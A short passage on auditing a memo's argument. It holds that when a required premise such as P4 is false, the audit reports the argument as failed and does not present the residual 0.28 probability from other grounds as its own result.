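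If a required premise turns out to be false, the audit should report that the memo's argument has failed. The conclusion may still have some probability on other grounds, such as the 0.28 that remains if P4 is false, but reporting that figure as the audit's result would suggest that it came from the memo's argument.
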